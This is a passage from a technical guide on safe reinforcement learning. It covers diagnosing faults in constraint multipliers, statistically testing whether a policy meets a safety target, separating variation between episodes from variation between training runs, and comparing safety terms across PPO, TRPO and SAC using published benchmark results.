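### From symptom to cause

Several faults produce the same curve, so the cause is rarely clear from the symptom alone. The last column gives a test to tell the likely causes apart.

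| Symptom | Likely cause | Deciding test |
|---|---|---|
| Violations increase as the multiplier rises | Sign error | Update once on an episode with cost but no reward; the costly action should become less likely |
| The multiplier keeps growing but violations don't fall | The multiplier cancels, or no policy can meet the limit | Multiply it by 10 on a fixed batch and see whether the gradient turns; if it does, train on cost alone to find the lowest achievable rate |
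| The multiplier and violations swing in turn | Delayed multiplier | Fix the multiplier at its average; the swings should stop |
| The multiplier falls to zero while new episodes are unsafe | Wrong units, discounting or episode ends | Pass a hand-written episode with a known cost through the code |
| The critic predicts far fewer violations than occur | Biased critic or too few violations in the data | Start new episodes from the same states with different actions and compare the outcomes with the predictions |
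| Far more batches lack a safety signal than the violation rate implies | Lost costs or a flag that resets | Count violations directly in the simulator's records |
| The policy is much safer than the limit requires | The multiplier is too high or falls too slowly, or the limit in the code is too strict | Lower the multiplier by hand and see whether the return rises within the limit |
| Cost and return are both near zero | The policy does nothing or ends episodes early | Compare it with a policy that stands still, and check episode lengths |
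| The policy is safe in training but unsafe in testing | Different action rules, or an average over earlier policies | Test the final policy with random and with average actions from the same starting states |

### Testing the final policy

Primal-dual methods may satisfy a limit only on average over training, so the engineer should freeze the final policy and test it in new episodes, with starting conditions not used in training or tuning.

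The number of test episodes needed depends on the safety level to be supported. If a policy completes an episode without a violation with probability $p$, it completes $n$ independent episodes without a violation with probability $p^n$. A policy that is at most 95% safe therefore has at most a 4.8% chance of completing 59 episodes without a violation, so such a run supports a safety level of at least 95% with 95% confidence. Higher safety levels require many more episodes, and a single violation increases the number needed by more than half.

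| Safety level to support | Episodes needed with no violation | Episodes needed with one violation |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

A policy needs to be considerably safer than the target to pass reliably. One that is safe in 99% of episodes has only a 55% chance of completing 59 episodes without a violation.

The engineer must choose the number of episodes and permitted violations before the test starts. Someone who starts again after every violation will eventually get a clean run from almost any policy. Testing many saved versions of a policy and keeping one that passes also makes it easier to pass by chance. If 20 versions each have a 95% chance of completing an episode without a violation, the chance that at least one completes 59 clean episodes is 63%, so the chosen version needs a new test.

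Meeting the safety target on average in testing is also limited evidence that a policy truly meets it. If 190 of 200 episodes are safe, the observed rate is 95%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 91% to 98%. Chen and colleagues tested each lunar lander policy on 200 landings, so they could tell whether a single policy met their 95% target only if its observed rate was well above or below 95%.

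### Variation between training runs

Running more test episodes gives a more precise estimate of one policy's safety, but finding out whether the algorithm would produce a safe policy again requires several training runs. Variation between episodes and variation between training runs need to be analyzed separately.

Suppose ten runs produce policies with an average safety of 95%, each measured over 200 episodes, and the standard deviation between the results is 4 percentage points. Chance differences between test episodes account for about 1.5 points. Variances add, so the policies themselves differ by about $\sqrt{4^2 - 1.5^2} = 3.7$ points. The standard error of the algorithm's average is $4/\sqrt{10} = 1.3$ points. Testing each policy on ten times as many episodes would reduce it only to 1.2, while doubling the number of training runs would reduce it to 0.9.

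Pooling the 2,000 test episodes from the ten runs and treating them as independent would hide this, because the standard error would be only 0.5 points.

Tomilin and colleagues measured how many runs are needed to compare methods. They trained each method 20 times on each of eight tasks and calculated the 95% confidence interval for average reward and cost. Its half-width was about 90% of the average with two runs, 40% with three and 22% with five, and shrank slowly after that. On the hardest tasks, it was still about 30% with 20 runs, because the agent learned nothing in some runs. In two tasks, the interval was narrower with three runs than with 20 because the first three happened to give similar results, so a small spread between three runs is not good evidence of reliability.

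A stable reward also does not imply stable safety. Ding and colleagues' four-legged robot generally kept a high reward across the same five seeds that gave mixed safety results.

Summary scores can exaggerate small differences in safety. At the middle difficulty level in CRAX, PPO-Lagrangian met the cost limit of 25 in all eight tasks, while PPO with a PID multiplier met it in only four. In the other four, the PID version's average costs were between 25.2 and 26.5, just above the limit. Average costs with confidence intervals would be more informative than a count of passes.

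### Policies that are safe because they do nothing

A policy can avoid collisions by never moving the robot. To detect this, the engineer can test a policy that stands still and a policy that acts at random, and report their returns alongside the trained policy's. Episode length also matters, because a robot that falls over immediately has little time to violate safety constraints.

A policy can stay under its cost limit while earning almost no return, so measuring safety alone can make a failed policy look successful. In the hardest version of Spider Lift in CRAX, a six-legged robot must walk while keeping four of its feet off the ground. Five of the seven safe learning methods had average costs between 1.1 and 1.6, far below the limit, but returns between 0.0 and 0.1. Plain PPO earned a return of 15.6 with a cost of 135.9.

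Strict penalties encourage this behaviour. In one HASARD experiment, violations ended the episode or caused severe losses in the game, and PPO-Lagrangian's return was at most 7% of plain PPO's in five of six tasks. In the sixth, Precipice Plunge, PPO-Lagrangian learned to climb down safely and earned a return of 194, compared with 38 for plain PPO, which jumped and ended the episode.

One safeguard is to set minimum levels of safety and reward before ranking methods. *SB-TRPO* (2025) identifies the safest method only among those with a positive reward, and the highest-reward method only among those with at least a 50% probability of being safe.

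A cost limit can be loose enough that an algorithm meets it without a safety term. In CRAX, plain PPO met the cost limit in the easiest versions of Humanoid Height and Walker Pathway. Meeting the limit in those tasks doesn't show that a safety term works, so every test should include the original algorithm.

### Testing one safety term with different learners

If a safety term works independently of the learner, it should have a similar effect when the engineer changes only the learner. A fair test would keep the safety quantity, limit, cost critic and multiplier rule the same across learners, give each learner the same amount of tuning, and include a version without the safety term. Because learners rarely end at the same safety level, the engineer should train each one with several limits, plot return against measured safety, and compare the curves where safety is equal.

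OmniSafe makes part of this easy. *SafeOR-Gym* (2025), a set of planning problems from operations research, uses it to run Lagrangian versions of TRPO, DDPG and SAC. The most informative published comparison is in *HASARD*, which describes safe learning methods as "inherently independent of any particular base RL algorithm". It tests an ordinary multiplier and a PID multiplier with both PPO and TRPO. The cost limit was 50 in Armament Burden, Volcanic Venture and Precipice Plunge, and 5 in the other tasks. Each cell shows return and cost.

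| Task | PPO, ordinary | TRPO, ordinary | PPO, PID | TRPO, PID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armament Burden | 7.5 / 52.4 | 4.1 / 48.6 | 9.0 / 49.8 | 0.4 / 8.2 |
| Volcanic Venture | 42.4 / 52.0 | 30.5 / 49.9 | 45.2 / 50.5 | 23.8 / 50.9 |
| Remedy Rush | 36.4 / 5.3 | 21.7 / 5.0 | 38.2 / 4.9 | 10.4 / 4.5 |
| Collateral Damage | 29.1 / 5.6 | 31.6 / 7.3 | 43.3 / 5.0 | 34.7 / 10.1 |
| Precipice Plunge | 147.2 / 45.0 | 177.9 / 309.2 | 231.5 / 43.9 | 172.9 / 299.5 |
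| Detonator's Dilemma | 21.5 / 5.6 | 16.8 / 6.9 | 26.5 / 5.3 | 12.8 / 6.8 |

The HASARD paper's results don't support its conclusion that the TRPO versions met the limits but had lower returns, much as plain TRPO had lower returns than plain PPO. In Precipice Plunge, plain PPO and plain TRPO had equal returns of 243.4, but with either safety term, the cost stayed below the limit under PPO and was about six times the limit under TRPO. The TRPO versions also clearly exceeded the limit in Collateral Damage and Detonator's Dilemma.

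In the first three tasks, the ordinary multiplier led to similar costs with both learners, so their returns can be roughly compared. The amount of return lost by adding the constraint depended on the learner. PPO lost 18% to 28% of the return it earned without a constraint, and TRPO lost 26% to 53%.

Which multiplier rule worked better also depended on the base algorithm. With PPO, the PID rule had a higher return and a lower cost than the ordinary rule in all six tasks, but with TRPO it had a lower return in five of them. PID gains are sensitive to the task, and gains that suited PPO may have been wrong for TRPO. Even so, someone who added the same safety term to TRPO without retuning the gains would have got these results.

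In Zhang and colleagues' driving task, the three multiplier rules ranked in the same order with PPO and TRPO. A ranking can therefore carry over from one algorithm to another even when the violation rates change.

A safety term can also fail on different tasks when the learner changes. In Liu and colleagues' results, CarGoal1 was the only task in which the ordinary multiplier exceeded the cost limit with both SAC and TD3. A safety term that passes its tests with one learner therefore still needs testing with another, even on the same task.

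Tomilin and colleagues compared PPO-Lagrangian with SAC-Lagrangian in four tasks, with 500 million steps for each. SAC-Lagrangian met the cost limit in all four. Its returns were lower than PPO-Lagrangian's in Point Goal and Ant Velocity, but its costs there were only 5.4 and 0.4, while PPO-Lagrangian used most of the allowed 25. Because SAC-Lagrangian was also safer in those two tasks, its lower returns don't show that the safety term works less well with SAC. The test also involved little old data, because the replay buffer held one million steps from 2,048 parallel simulations, which is only the last 488 steps of each.

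Their tuning experiments also show that a setting unrelated to safety can reverse the ranking of algorithms. In Point Push, where a robot pushes a block to a goal, they reduced PPO's clipping range from 0.3 to 0.1. The return of PPO-Lagrangian rose from 25 to 81 with almost no change in safety cost, and its PID version and P3O improved by similar amounts. All three had lower returns than FOCOPS before the change and higher returns after it. A comparison with default settings may therefore measure how well each learner suits the task rather than how well it works with the safety term.

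*SteinGate* (2026) also tries to separate the effect of the safety mechanism from that of the learner. It includes PPO versions of Sauté and Simmer, two methods that add the remaining safety budget to the state, alongside the TRPO versions in its main comparison. The PPO versions exceeded the limit by less than the Lagrangian methods, but still exceeded it often.

Implementation details matter less when the learner and the task stay the same. Tomilin and colleagues trained PPO-Lagrangian on nearly identical Ant speed-limit tasks in CRAX and in Safety-Gymnasium, where they used OmniSafe. Over ten runs, both versions reached a return of about 3,000 with costs close to 25, although CRAX needed about 1 million steps and OmniSafe about 1.9 million. Reproducing a known result like this is a useful check before moving a safety term to a new learner.

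All these comparisons use cumulative costs. Chen and colleagues claimed that a gradient of the whole-episode safety probability does not depend on the algorithm, but none of these comparisons tests moving such a gradient from one learner to another.
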